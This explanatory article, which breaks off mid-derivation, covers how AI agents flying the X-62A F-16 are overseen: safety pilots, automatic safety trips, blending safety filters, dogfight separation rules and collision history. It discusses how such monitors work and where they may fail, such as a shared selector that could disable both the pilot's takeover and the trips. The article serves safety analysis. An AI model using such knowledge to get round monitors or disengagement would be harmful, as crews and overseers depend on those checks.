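# Safety of aircraft flown by AI with a safety pilot on board: disengagement, collision avoidance and dogfight rules

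## What a safety pilot does when an AI flies a fighter

Since December 2022, AI agents have flown a modified F-16 fighter over the California desert with a safety pilot in the cockpit. The agents are trained software that chooses the aircraft's manoeuvres. The safety pilot is a qualified pilot who watches the software and can take over at any moment. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, described the job as taking control if anything went awry. The aircraft is the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat research F-16 of the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, and its first AI flights came out of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme.

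The safety pilot's job got harder in September 2023, when AI agents began to fly practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). The crew usually have some height in which to recover if the software goes wrong while the aircraft is alone over an empty range, but they may have very little height or time if it is pointed at another aircraft with people on board.

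The X-62A suited this work partly because it already carried a pilot whose job was to take back control. Since the 1990s it had imitated the handling of other aircraft, from a C-17 transport to a business jet, so that test pilots could learn how they felt to fly while a second pilot stood ready to switch back to normal F-16 controls. Breaking Defense (2023) listed the human on board as one reason the aircraft is so well suited to proving AI algorithms.

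### Who is involved, and who can stop the test

Press accounts of the dogfights give little detail about who did what. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes the roles more fully, as part of planning for a different test. It analyzes the hazards of a hypothetical flight called "Have Leash", in which a neural network would fly the X-62A (or a Learjet with similar equipment) up to a crewed lead aircraft and join it in formation. Formation flying is gentler than dogfighting, and the dogfight team may have divided the work differently, but the aircraft and the school are the same.

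In that plan, the safety pilot does most of the flying to the test range and between test points. A test point is one planned run of the experimental controller. During it, the safety pilot does not fly but keeps track of both aircraft, watches for undesirable but permitted behaviour, such as loitering in the other aircraft's jet wash, and stays ready to take the controls. The second crew member, a test pilot or engineer, selects the test point and switches the AI on and off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* described a similar arrangement before the real dogfights, in which two pilots flew in the X-62A and switched between AI agents to compare them. DARPA's programme manager said the pilots never had to take control from the AI.

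The safety pilot normally sits in the back. FlightGlobal reported that the rear-seat pilot keeps full pilot-in-command functions, and that the safety pilot sat behind Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall when he rode in the X-62A in May 2024. The exception is Hobbs and colleagues, who put the safety pilot in front.

The pilot of the other aircraft can turn away or call off the fight by radio, but cannot control the X-62A. On the ground, control room staff choose the test points and can decide to end a test, while a test conductor watches data from the aircraft and talks to both crews. The signals from the ground to the AI's aircraft that Hobbs and colleagues list are data confirmations and spoken words, none of which disconnects the AI. The X-62A has equipment that permits control from the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*, but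 a safety pilot still flies along when it is used. Under the Have Leash plan, the ground team and the crews of the lead aircraft and the AI's aircraft may each stop the test over a safety concern. The safety pilot has the final say and should keep the lead aircraft in sight throughout.

In the early dogfights, the AI agent only flew the aircraft, while humans locked onto the targets. The X-62A's AI first locked onto targets itself in a series of tests that ended in April 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

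### Fly-by-wire and control authority

In older aeroplanes, rods and cables connect the pilot's stick to the control surfaces, the movable panels on the wings and tail that pitch, roll and yaw the aircraft. The F-16 is fly-by-wire, so moving the stick sends an electrical signal to a flight computer, which compares the pilot's request with sensor readings and then commands the actuators that move the surfaces. The actuators respond the same way whether the request came from a pilot or from software, which is one of the reasons testers like the F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine has reported that the aircraft's digital flight control system can accommodate an AI agent on board. The X-62A also has a second flight control system that runs beside the normal one. An experimental controller connected to it can move the tail surfaces, ailerons and rudder, and set the thrust, over nearly the full range.

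Control authority is the power to move the controls, including any limits engineers set on it. An AI agent on the X-62A has broad command of the control surfaces, but only within a range of speeds, angles and loads that is smaller than the F-16's own. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this margin gives the safety pilot room to recover the aircraft after a test crosses a boundary.

An agent can lose its authority when the pilot or a monitor disconnects it, or when a filter alters its commands before they reach the controls.

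Edwards Air Force Base has stated that the X-62A's safety pilots have an "independent ability to disengage the AI" and that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. On the more ordinary F-16s that the Air Force has since converted for AI flight, the pilot changes between human and AI control by flipping a switch, according to DARPA (2026).

A monitor can also cut off the AI automatically. On the X-62A, this is called a safety trip. When a quantity such as airspeed or angle of attack nears its limit, the system cuts off the experimental controller and returns the aircraft to its normal controls and a human pilot. This return is a disengagement, whether a person or the system triggers it.

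The pilot's switch may not be fully separate from the monitor. In Hobbs and colleagues' functional diagram for a hypothetical test, a pilot who wants control sends a request to the monitor, which tells a selector to pass on the pilot's commands instead of the AI's. A safety trip goes through the same selector, so a fault there could stop both from working. The real wiring may well have another path, but the word "independent" in the Edwards statement doesn't establish that, since it could mean only that the pilot can press the switch without anyone else's help.

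A safety filter can change an AI agent's commands while leaving the agent connected. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a filter they flew on the X-62A. It continually calculates whether the aircraft could still reach safe flight through a backup manoeuvre, a pre-planned action such as a return to level flight. It then blends the incoming command with the backup command using a number, λ. At λ = 0 the incoming command passes through unchanged, at λ = 1 the backup command replaces it, and values in between mix the two. If an agent dived towards a minimum altitude, it would have full authority while the aircraft was high and progressively less as the aircraft neared the minimum. In the five reported flights, the incoming commands came from a human pilot, who at times deliberately tried to break the limits. The filter kept the aircraft within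 them in all fourteen scenarios. This is good evidence for the filter, but weaker evidence of how it would work with an AI agent, whose commands might come faster or in stranger patterns than a pilot's.

After a disengagement, the safety pilot is flying the aircraft, possibly at an awkward angle and with an opponent close by. If a filter intervenes instead, the test continues, and the pilot has to keep track of whether the latest turn came from the agent or from the filter's correction. Hobbs and colleagues therefore included a status signal to show the crew whether the filter is active, intervening, off or faulty.

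### The shape of a dogfight

Pilots divide air combat by distance. Within visual range they can fight by sight, and the danger of collision is greatest at short range. Beyond visual range they depend on radar, other sensors and long-range missiles. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), its manual for practice combat, sets the boundary at 5 nautical miles, a little over 9 kilometres. In May and June 2025, an AI agent flew a Swedish Gripen E in practice combat beyond visual range against a crewed Gripen over the Baltic, with a safety pilot on board, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*. By September 2026, AI-flown mock dogfights were routine in the United States and combat beyond visual range was the next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.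 (A CCA is an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with crewed fighters.)

A dogfight is a fight within visual range, and much of it is a contest to get behind the other aircraft and stay there. From behind, a pilot can aim a gun or a short-range missile at an opponent who can do little to shoot back. The defender usually turns hard to stay out of the pursuer's aim or to make the pursuer overshoot. The pursuer can point straight at the defender, ahead of it to close the distance, or behind it to avoid overshooting. Test teams can start a practice fight from whichever position they want to study. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the 2023 series progressed from defensive flying to attack, and included fights that began head to head or with one aircraft at a disadvantage.

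Two fighters that start head-to-head fly toward each other and pass, a moment pilots call the merge. It comes quickly because their closing speed, the rate at which the distance between them shrinks, is the sum of their two speeds. Two fighters flying nose to nose at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or about 1,520 feet per second, and cover the 5 nautical miles of visual range in 20 seconds. In a tail chase, the closing speed is only the difference between the two speeds, so a fighter with a 50-knot advantage would take six minutes to close the same distance.

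An aircraft turns out of the way by banking and pulling, so that its lift both holds it up and moves it sideways. Load factor is lift divided by weight, and the crew feel it as g. In a level turn at 60 degrees of bank, the load factor is 2 and everyone on board feels twice as heavy as usual. Task & Purpose reported that the manoeuvres on Kendall's flight went up to 5 g. At 450 knots, a level 5 g turn has a radius of roughly 3,700 feet, which is tight for a jet but very wide compared with the gap between two aircraft at the merge. Starting from straight flight, and ignoring the time it takes to roll into the bank, such a turn moves the aircraft only about 80 feet sideways in the first second and about 315 feet in two seconds. The fighters in the head-on example close by more than 3,000 feet in those two seconds.

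G-forces can impair the safety pilot but not the software. Hobbs and colleagues list loss of consciousness under g among the ways a pilot's abilities might fail, along with disorientation, excessive workload, fixation on a target and distraction by the autonomous aircraft's behaviour.

### Training rules, test limits and rules of engagement

Training rules are the standing rules that keep practice combat safe. For American crews, they are in the U.S. Air Force manual and include a minimum distance of 500 feet between aircraft in ordinary daytime air-to-air practice and a "knock it off" call that ends a fight when someone sees danger. The manual applies to aircrew and the controllers who work with them. An AI agent is neither, so presumably the people on board are responsible for its compliance.

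The test team writes test limits for a particular flight or series of flights. For Have Leash, Hobbs and colleagues assumed daylight, clear weather, a fixed minimum and maximum altitude, no other traffic nearby except a photographer's aircraft, and a lead aircraft that would fly a pre-planned path. The X-62A's reduced envelope of speeds and loads is also a test limit. Test limits can be far stricter than the training rules, and they can lapse when the test ends.

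Rules of engagement are orders from military authorities about when, and against whom, forces may use weapons in real operations. They don't govern these flights, which are mock fights between aircraft on the same side. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the AI had trained in simulation under a range of "mission rules of engagement", but in context the phrase seems to mean the conditions of a practice fight. Whether an AI should ever decide to fire is a serious question, but it is separate from whether these tests are safe.

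Training rules and test limits govern the flights, but some are easier for a machine to enforce than others. A computer can easily check airspeed against a limit, for example. The monitor that Hobbs and colleagues describe checks only quantities of this kind, which concern the aircraft's own condition, so an AI agent could stay within every monitored limit while flying straight at the other F-16. A separate collision-avoidance function and the safety pilot are responsible for the distance between the aircraft.

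Hobbs and colleagues describe Have Raider, a 2015 project in which conventional software, rather than a trained AI agent, was to fly the VISTA into formation with another aircraft. The VISTA's automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions only recorded when it would have stepped in, and the safety pilot was primarily responsible for preventing a collision. When an AI agent is flying toward an opponent head-on, the same arrangement depends on whether the safety pilot has time to catch what the automatic protection misses.

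## Automatic disconnection of test controllers on the VISTA aircraft, 1992 to 2022

The VISTA is a variable-stability aircraft, which means it carries a computer that changes how it responds to the controls so that it can imitate other aircraft in flight. In *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development*, Bailey and Landers rank testing designs that have not yet flown as its first purpose, ahead of research and training test pilots. The VISTA first flew in April 1992. Its simulation system was tested in 63 flights between July 1994 and January 1995, according to Thurling and Landers (2001) in *VISTA*, a briefing from the Test Pilot School and Calspan, the contractor that ran the aircraft. Calspan traded for some years as Veridian and then as part of General Dynamics.

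The imitation works by feedback. An aeroplane disturbed in pitch behaves a little like a weight on a spring: it has a natural frequency, which governs how quickly the nose responds, and a damping, which governs how soon the nodding dies away. A computer can change both by adding two terms to the command that reaches the tail:

δ = δₚ + k₁α + k₂q

Here δₚ is the tail movement the pilot asks for, α is the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and q is the rate at which the nose is pitching. k₁ mainly affects the frequency and k₂ the damping. Changing them can make the same F-16 feel like a sluggish transport or a twitchy prototype. Since its recent upgrade, the X-62A has used a system based on model following, in which the computer calculates how the simulated aircraft would move and then drives the F-16's controls to match. Hatch (2023) wrote in *Outgoing director of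 research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* that the system can simulate any aircraft this way.

Some of the aircraft worth imitating with the VISTA are hard to fly. In September 1995, the first research project to use the VISTA had four pilots land it with ten different pitch responses. *A Limited Evaluation of Predicting Pilot Opinion of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Kivioja, Larson and colleagues, 1996) reports that one pilot fell into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which each correction comes too late and makes the next swing worse, while lining up with the runway. The pilot had enough height to ease off the controls and let the oscillation die out, but it came back just before touchdown, when the aircraft was too low for that. The pilot afterwards rated the aircraft as one in which control was in question. Crews often flew the VISTA to find bad handling of this kind. Bill Gray,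 the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said in *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A, paves way for Skyborg autonomous flight tests* (Casem, 2021) that the VISTA had let almost a thousand students and staff practise on aircraft with "dangerously poor flying qualities".

Some aircraft before the VISTA also needed a second pilot for this reason. Calspan flew the NT-33A, a converted jet trainer, and the Total In-Flight Simulator, a converted transport with one cockpit for the simulation and a separate safety cockpit. *Flight and Aerospace Research* (Weingarten, 2004) lists 220 flight hours for the NT-33A, 614 for the transport and 336 for the VISTA under a five-year contract from 1994 to 1999. Calspan also had its own variable-stability Learjets. The same report lists the training of Test Pilot School instructors as VISTA safety pilots, so the job already required special preparation when safety pilots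 had only conventional software to guard against.

Some of the software tested on the VISTA changed its own behaviour in flight, which made it more like an AI agent than software that imitates another jet in a fixed way. In 1996, the aircraft flew a "self-designing controller" that worked out in real time how the aircraft was responding while the crew simulated the loss of one horizontal tail. Thurling and Landers reported that the aircraft handled well enough to land. Twenty years later, the VISTA tested an adaptive controller meant to help pilots save a damaged or out-of-control aeroplane (Norris, 2016, *Adaptive Safety System Flies On Variable Stability F-16*). In their 2001 briefing, Thurling and Landers had already proposed using the VISTA to test unproven control laws for uncrewed aircraft, and they included air-to-air engagements among the possible tests.

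### Which seat holds which controls

In an ordinary two-seat F-16, the pilot in command sits in front. On the VISTA, engineers moved that pilot's controls to the back. The front seat went to the person Thurling and Landers call the "customer", usually a test pilot evaluating the simulated aircraft, whose stick and pedals feed the simulation computers. When the VISTA imitated the F-22, for example, the front-seat pilot used a side stick programmed to feel like the F-22's. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the F-22's own control laws would run in the VISTA's computers.

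The rear cockpit has conventional F-16 controls with one addition. Johnson (2002), in *Suppression of Pilot-Induced Oscillation (PIO)*, explains that a small motor moves the rear throttle to follow commands from the front while the simulation system is running. The safety pilot's throttle should therefore be in about the right position when the system disconnects, so thrust shouldn't change abruptly.

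Johnson states that only the safety pilot could engage the simulation system. According to Kivioja and colleagues, either pilot could disengage it by hand, and the safety pilot could cut off the front-seat stick and throttle if there was a problem with the experimental controls or the aircraft's handling. It was sensible to let either pilot stop the experiment but leave starting it to the safety pilot, who would have to recover the aircraft.

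Manual disconnection also covers dangers that have no numerical limit. During the 1995 landings, the evaluating pilot began each approach 300 feet to the left of the runway centreline and, at 300 feet above the ground, swerved across to land in a painted box. Such an approach can go wrong while speed, load and angle of attack all stay normal, and either pilot could break it off if it looked unsafe.

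### What happens in a safety trip

The automatic part of the system monitors quantities that are easier to measure. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reports that it monitors more than 200 limits. Hobbs and colleagues list examples of what such a monitor may check. Several describe the aircraft's motion, such as airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip (the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from one side) and roll rate, and others are upward and sideways loads. Nearly half of the list concerns the control surfaces, including how far and how fast each has moved. A surface already moving at its maximum speed will fall behind its commands, and the delay can start an oscillation. Johnson gives the VISTA's fastest actuator rate as about 69 degrees per second.

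Kivioja and colleagues also list sensor failures, computer failures and structural vibration. They counted over 100 automatic trips, about half the later figure. Either engineers added many more after 1995 or the two figures were counted differently.

These limits can be much tighter than the F-16's own. In 2001, the load factor limits with the simulation system running were +6.8 and −2.44 g, whereas an ordinary F-16 can pull about 9 g.

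A trip doesn't always wait for the limit. Johnson wrote that many of the VISTA's trips were predictive and would disconnect the system if the aircraft was approaching a structural limit at a significant rate. A simple rule of this kind would add to the present load factor the amount it will gain in the next few tenths of a second, and trip if the total reaches the limit. Suppose the look-ahead is 0.3 seconds and the limit is 6.8 g. If the load is rising gently, at 1 g per second, the trip comes at 6.5 g. In a snatched pull that adds 6 g per second, it comes at only 5 g. (These numbers illustrate the principle and are not the VISTA's settings.)

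When a trip fires, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot, according to The Air Current. Designers gave the F-16 very little natural stability, so a computer must keep making small corrections from the moment the experimental software stops, or the aircraft could pitch out of control. The original flight control computer can make these corrections using the normal F-16 control laws, because the simulation software doesn't replace it, as Calspan (2022) explained.

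If the trip happens halfway through a hard rolling turn, the safety pilot may take over an F-16 that is stable and responds normally but is steeply banked with its nose low. A heavy aircraft also takes time to change its motion. Gray, who flew as a safety pilot in the ACE programme, called the experience "disconcerting". He told The Air Current that after a trip "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because the situation still seems to be getting worse before it slowly improves.

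How much that second matters depends on the aircraft's height. In a 30-degree dive at 400 knots, an F-16 loses about 340 feet every second, which hardly matters three miles up. A second would have mattered a great deal in the 1995 landing tests, where the rule was that the safety pilot took control immediately if the system tripped off. The pilot has to know beforehand which of the two responses the situation calls for, since there is little time to decide afterwards.

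FlightGlobal has reported that the rear cockpit has a repeater showing the front pilot's head-up display, so the safety pilot can follow what the experimental controller or evaluating pilot is trying to do. In 2001, the simulation system's main menu included a page headed "Safety trips". Thurling and Landers do not mention a warning light or tone, and Gray mostly describes the view outside and the feel of the aircraft. A warning would still help, because the pilot would not have to wonder whether the system had tripped or the experimental controller was still flying the aircraft.

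### Why the software can change while the monitor stays the same

A fault in a fighter's flight control software could destroy the aircraft, so each new version needs checking and approval before flight, which normally makes changes slow. The VISTA's simulation computers did not need most of this review. Thurling and Landers described them as "NOT safety of flight critical" and said engineers could reprogram them with little administrative work and have the aircraft ready to fly in less than an hour.

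This is only reasonable if something else protects the aircraft when the program is bad. On the VISTA, the trips, the original flight control computer and the safety pilot provide that protection. The trips respond to what the aircraft is doing, so a high roll rate trips the system whether the cause is a coding error, a clumsy pilot or a neural network. The case for the aircraft's safety therefore doesn't depend on what is in the experimental program, and doesn't have to be made again for each new one.

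Similar reasoning applies to the sensors. In Thurling and Landers's equipment layout, the F-16's own rate gyroscopes are in sets of four and those of the simulation system are in pairs. By comparing four readings, a computer can identify a faulty one and ignore it. If it has only two and they disagree, it cannot determine which is wrong. That would be a serious weakness in a system that has to keep the aircraft in the air, but an experimental system can disconnect when its readings disagree.

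The upgrade that prepared the X-62A for AI added computing power and a software link through which an agent could fly the aircraft. Casem wrote in 2021 that the upgrade would fully replace the simulation system, but The Air Current reports that it left the core system of trips unchanged. When Calspan announced the first flight of the new simulation system on September 20, 2022, it called the unmodified safety systems the "ultimate risk mitigator" for AI testing. Hatch reported that the team had in some cases flown an updated agent in as little as 14 hours.

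It is safer to claim only that the trips are independent of the program under test, because these sources don't establish that they are independent of every computer, wire and switch the program uses. Hobbs and colleagues describe the monitor as part of the simulation system, which the upgrade was to replace. The sources' statements are compatible if the trips occupy hardware or software that the engineers didn't change.

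Test teams also reduced risk by trying configurations in advance. In 1995, pilots first took the simulated aircraft that engineers expected to handle worst to about 10,000 feet and tried tracking and pitching tasks there before anyone decided whether to attempt a landing. A safety pilot or a staff pilot from the school had flown every configuration before the evaluating pilots did. This works well for fixed feedback settings, because the aircraft will respond in much the same way next time. An AI agent chooses its manoeuvres according to the situation, so a pilot who flies with it for an hour sees a much smaller share of what it might do. Frequent updates reduce that share further, so the AI flights probably depend more on automatic disconnection than the earlier flights did.

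### False trips and lost test points

A trip usually ends the test point, whether or not it was needed to save the aircraft. For the 1995 landings, the project team asked Calspan to simulate 18 pitch responses. The team dropped six because the system either tripped off in flight or reproduced the requested response poorly; the report doesn't separate the two causes. It dropped another two as near-duplicates and flew the remaining ten. The more extreme a simulated aircraft is, the more likely it is to reach a limit, which is unfortunate because testers often want to see the extremes.

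Flight time is also limited. Johnson's project in October 2001 had about 13 hours of evaluation flying and allowed roughly seven minutes for each configuration, so a few unwanted trips could use up a noticeable part of a flight. Johnson's team was testing ROVER, a program meant to detect severe pilot-induced oscillations and then filter the pilot's commands. If a safety trip occurred during a run, the team counted it as evidence of a real oscillation and checked whether ROVER had detected it.

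ROVER was an experiment and not part of the VISTA's protection, but its results show how hard it is to set thresholds. It classified an oscillation as severe when four conditions were all met: the swings in pitch rate exceeded 12 degrees per second, the swings in the commanded tail angle exceeded 5 degrees, the aircraft's motion lagged the pilot's command by more than 65 degrees of a 360-degree cycle, and each cycle lasted between about 0.8 and 6.3 seconds. Its results matched the pilots' judgement 72 percent of the time, short of the team's pass mark of 80 percent. Most of the errors were false detections. Johnson was able to raise the figure to 82 percent by adjusting the thresholds afterwards on the recorded data.

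Raising a threshold to prevent false alarms can make a real alarm come too late. In Johnson's simulations, an unstable aircraft often went out of control within two or three seconds, before the lag had reached 65 degrees, so he chose 45 degrees for that case. The flight team still used 65 degrees for every aircraft, because changing it would have required an extra setup step in the air. Designers of a safety trip face the same choice with more at stake. Losing seven minutes of testing is much better than losing an aircraft, so they would presumably accept many unnecessary trips.

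AI developers can reduce the number of disconnections by training agents to avoid the trip limits. Hobbs and colleagues proposed ending a simulated training run when the agent reaches a limit, so that it earns no further reward. They also wanted the separate collision avoidance system to operate within the trip limits, and asked how large a buffer it would need to keep the monitor from repeatedly ending the test.

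### What "low risk" meant

Gray told The Air Current that every AI flight test up to then had been "low risk", meaning a risk "no greater than just normally flying an F-16". He credited much of this to the automatic safety trips. His team was letting what he called "completely unproven robots" fly the aircraft, and had not changed the system that protected it from them.

The low-risk rating is more believable because an earlier project had received the same one. In 2001 a three-member safety review board rated Johnson's project low risk, although the test pilots were trying to provoke oscillations and some of the simulated aircraft were unstable. A board rates the whole arrangement of test plan, limits, trips and safety pilot, so the rating is little evidence of how well the software behaves. An agent could fly badly throughout a low-risk test. The standard of comparison is ordinary F-16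 flying, which has its own dangers.

Testers may also be tempted to use the added safety margin to take more risks. Thurling and Landers advertised the pilot on board as a reason to be more aggressive when testing failures or pushing towards the edge of the flight envelope. That is a sensible use of a safety system, up to a point, but it means a good record with the trips doesn't imply that the same flights would have been safe without them.

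The trips alone explain the rating least well when a second aircraft is involved. On six of Johnson's flights, the VISTA chased a T-38 trainer, starting 2,500 to 3,000 feet behind it and pulling hard towards its tail while the T-38 varied its turn between 2 and 4 g. Because the trips respond only to the VISTA's own condition, keeping the two aircraft apart depended on the crews and the rules they flew by.

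## Separation rules for practice dogfights and the record of mid-air collisions

When two fighters practise combat, they avoid colliding mainly through written rules and their crews' eyesight. The US Air Force manual, AFMAN 11-214, is dated November 29, 2022 and replaced a July 2020 edition. Its minimum separation of 500 feet has exceptions and depends on several other rules to work. According to the US Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering*, an older text for student pilots, each such rule arose partly from serious and even tragic mistakes.

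British rules leave the exact limits to local orders. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *Air Combat Manoeuvring, Basic Fighter Manoeuvres and Basic Helicopter Manoeuvres*, commanders should set at least a minimum height, a minimum separation and manoeuvring limits. In a proposed amendment to its formation-flying rules, the Authority also asks commanders to state when tactical training may depart from the normal rules for avoiding collisions, and to brief another way of keeping aircraft apart.

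### The 500-foot bubble

The 500-foot minimum in the U.S. Air Force manual is slant range, the straight-line distance between the aircraft, so height counts as well as sideways distance. Two F-16s that pass 300 feet apart sideways and 400 feet apart in height are exactly at the limit. The minimum rises to 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather, for students in basic and qualification training, and in practice with large aircraft such as bombers and tankers. It is 1,500 feet in a night exercise in which the defender may use only a set list of manoeuvres.

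The time the bubble gives depends on the closing speed. A fighter overtaking another by 50 knots takes about six seconds to cover 500 feet. Two fighters closing head-on at 900 knots cover it in a third of a second, which is too short for anyone to react. In a head-on pass, the bubble is therefore an allowance for misjudging where the two paths will run. The U.S. Navy training material gives a similar reason for the figure, which is that closure rates are often difficult to perceive.

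Pilots have to act well before they reach 500 feet to stay outside that distance. For the F-22, the Air Force manual requires attackers to stop simulated weapons use by 1,000 feet so that they stay out of the aircraft's 500-foot bubble.

The manual requires more separation from remotely piloted aircraft. Crews who have both radio and visual contact with one must keep 1,000 feet away. Before they have any contact, they must stay at least 1,000 feet above or below its expected position, or 5 nautical miles to the side. The X-62A has a pilot on board, so the ordinary 500 feet presumably applies to it, but an uncrewed fighter running the same software might need 1,000 feet.

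### Passing head-on

Until the pilots can see each other, they normally stay in separate height bands at least 1,000 feet apart, or 500 feet apart below 5,000 feet. The bands no longer guarantee separation once any pilot starts manoeuvring by sight.

Pilots who meet head-on need a convention because they can easily dodge into each other. The Air Force rule is that each aircraft clears to the right unless doing so would make the flight paths cross. For example, if each pilot already sees the other well off to the right, two right turns would bring them together, so they should pass right side to right side. The pilot whose aircraft has the higher nose tries to pass above the other if there is enough speed to trade for height. The U.S. Navy rule is to keep to the established trend and turn right only if there is none. Pilots also announce their intentions by radio.

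Head-on gun attacks make this harder, because a pilot must point the aircraft almost at the target to aim. The manual limits them by aspect, the angle from the target's tail, where 0 degrees is directly behind the target and 180 degrees is directly in front. Attackers must stop any gun attack at more than 135 degrees of aspect once within 9,000 feet. They must also break off a head-on missile attack before 9,000 feet if they are pointing straight at the target, and manoeuvre aggressively enough to stay outside the minimum range.

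Two aircraft closing at 900 knots cover 9,000 feet in just under six seconds. An aircraft in a level 5 g turn needs about 2.5 seconds to move 500 feet sideways, and the gap shrinks by some 3,800 feet in that time. If the other pilot does nothing to help, this leaves about 3.4 seconds for the pilot to decide, roll into the turn and correct any misjudgement. The manual does not explain its figure, but a limit of 4,000 feet would clearly have left too little time.

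### The altitude floor

Unrestricted dogfighting requires a height of at least 5,000 feet above the ground, 5 nautical miles of visibility and a visible horizon. Below 5,000 feet, pilots may practise only a more limited form, without rolling or exaggerated vertical manoeuvres. The defender must stay level or climb, and the fight ends once the defender has turned 180 degrees.

Most of this is to prevent collisions with the ground, which a pilot looking over a shoulder at an opponent may not notice approaching. A separate rule limits the dive angle below 5,000 feet to one degree for every 100 feet of height, up to 45 degrees, so a pilot at 3,000 feet may dive at 30 degrees. At a steady 400 knots, this keeps the aircraft at least eight seconds from flat ground at any height. Recovering from the steepest permitted dive with a 5 g pull takes roughly 1,000 feet, so a pilot who starts at 5,000 feet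 can react several seconds late and still survive.

### Losing sight and stopping the fight

Pilots must assume that their adversaries do not see them and may manoeuvre unpredictably. A pilot who loses sight of another aircraft must first get safely clear of it and stay clear until it is in view again. In a fight, an attacker who loses sight turns away from the defender's last known position, while a defender who has lost sight and no longer has a clear picture of the situation flies predictably. In either case, the pilot calls "no joy" on the radio. The difference makes sense because two pilots who both turned away blindly might turn towards each other.

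Keeping track of even one opponent is hard. The manual bans close-in practice fights among three separate sides and limits a visual fight to eight aircraft.

"Knock it off" ends the whole exercise. Crews call it when a dangerous situation is developing, an aircraft outside the exercise enters the area, a malfunction affects safety, or someone loses situational awareness (knowing where everyone is and what they are doing). Each crew answers in turn with its call sign, stops manoeuvring, clears its flight path and goes to a safe altitude. Nobody resumes until the leader gives verbal clearance.

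"Terminate" stops one fight within a larger exercise when safety is not at risk, for example because an aircraft has crossed the edge of the practice area. A pilot can signal it by rocking the wings, and every aircraft within 5 nautical miles of that fight must stop manoeuvring with the aircraft that called it. If two aircraft come closer than the minimum range, the pilots have to judge, probably within a second or two, whether safety was compromised. They should call "knock it off" if it was and "terminate" if it was not.

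### How often fighters collide

The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reported that DARPA's video about the 2023 dogfights showed figures for mishaps and deaths in F-16 and F/A-18 dogfight training between 2000 and 2016. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told reporters there had been dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the last few decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

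Dozens of collisions over several decades is perhaps one to three a year, among a very large number of practice fights. After a fatal collision in 2008, the chief investigator, Brigadier General Joseph Reynes, told reporters that Air Combat Command's crews flew the same manoeuvres "every day thousands of times", according to Fox News (2015). Any one fight is therefore very unlikely to end in a collision. A short series of AI dogfights without a collision is weak evidence that the AI is as safe as a human, because human pilots would almost certainly complete the same series without a collision too.

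On February 20, 2008, two F-15Cs collided over the Gulf of Mexico. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 Collision Due to Pilot Error* describes a one-against-one, high-aspect practice fight, in which the aircraft approach each other from the front. One pilot died and the other ejected. Both aircraft, together worth $83.3 million, were lost. Air Combat Command's *F-15 Accident Report Released* (2008) attributes the accident to pilot error because both pilots failed to clear their flight paths or anticipate the collision. According to Fox News, Reynes said both had excellent qualifications and flying records. The board also considered whether a long grounding of the F-15 had dulled their skills and, according to FlightGlobal, found that the grounding did not contribute to the accident.

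Fighters also collide in simpler flying, so the dozens Valpiani mentions may include accidents outside dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Caused Fatal Collision* describes an F-16 pilot who died in a collision after failing to slow down while rejoining the flight leader at night. On June 7, 2016, two F-16Cs collided head-on over Georgia at about 9:14 p.m., according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*.

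In another case, an F-16 instructor demonstrating an intercept hit a target aircraft that was not manoeuvring. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the instructor had approached too fast and with too little separation, and that investigators blamed overconfidence, fatigue and lack of discipline, among other things. An AI agent doesn't get tired, but it could still approach too fast if its training had not taught it to slow down.

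### The Kansas collision of 2014

On October 20, 2014, two F-16Cs of the Oklahoma Air National Guard took off from Tulsa at 2:03 p.m. to practise fighting as a pair against a third F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Error Caused F-16 Midair Collision* reports that the instructor, with more than 2,400 hours in the F-16, was the "engaged" pilot, who fights the adversary directly. The student, with 106 hours, was to support the instructor.

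During the fight, the student lost sight of the instructor, and the two aircraft collided near Moline. The instructor ejected with minor injuries. The student flew home with five feet of the right wing missing, according to Air Force Times (2015), and the damage came to about $22 million.

The rule about losing sight failed in this collision. The flight took place under an earlier edition of the manual, but the principle is old. The investigators found that the student had neither kept the instructor in view nor kept the two flight paths apart. AVweb's *Air Force Releases Report On F-16 Collision* gives some of the causes. The student was inexperienced and task-saturated, meaning too busy to keep up with everything that needed attention. The instructor misperceived the other jet's turn, and the two pilots did not communicate properly.

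### Turning the rules into software

A speaker in DARPA's video said the training rules "codify the airman safety and ethical norms" and that the AI agents broke none of them in the 2023 campaign. This analysis starts from the wording of the Air Force manual, but the ACE teams may well have coded the rules differently.

Some of the rules are easy to code. With a terrain map, a computer can check the aircraft's height against the 5,000-foot limit or calculate the steepest permitted dive. The limit on head-on gun attacks requires only range and aspect, because it bars firing when the aspect is over 135 degrees and the range is under 9,000 feet. In the video, Daniela Rus of MIT, one of ACE's academic partners, described this "if-then" programming as very powerful under the right conditions, The War Zone reported. She recommended machine learning where conditions change too fast to write clear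 rules for them.

The 500-foot rule is harder than it looks. Checking the present distance is useless in a head-on pass, because the aircraft cross the whole bubble in a third of a second. The software has to predict how close they will come. If r is the opponent's position relative to the AI's aircraft, v is the opponent's relative velocity, and both aircraft fly straight, then:

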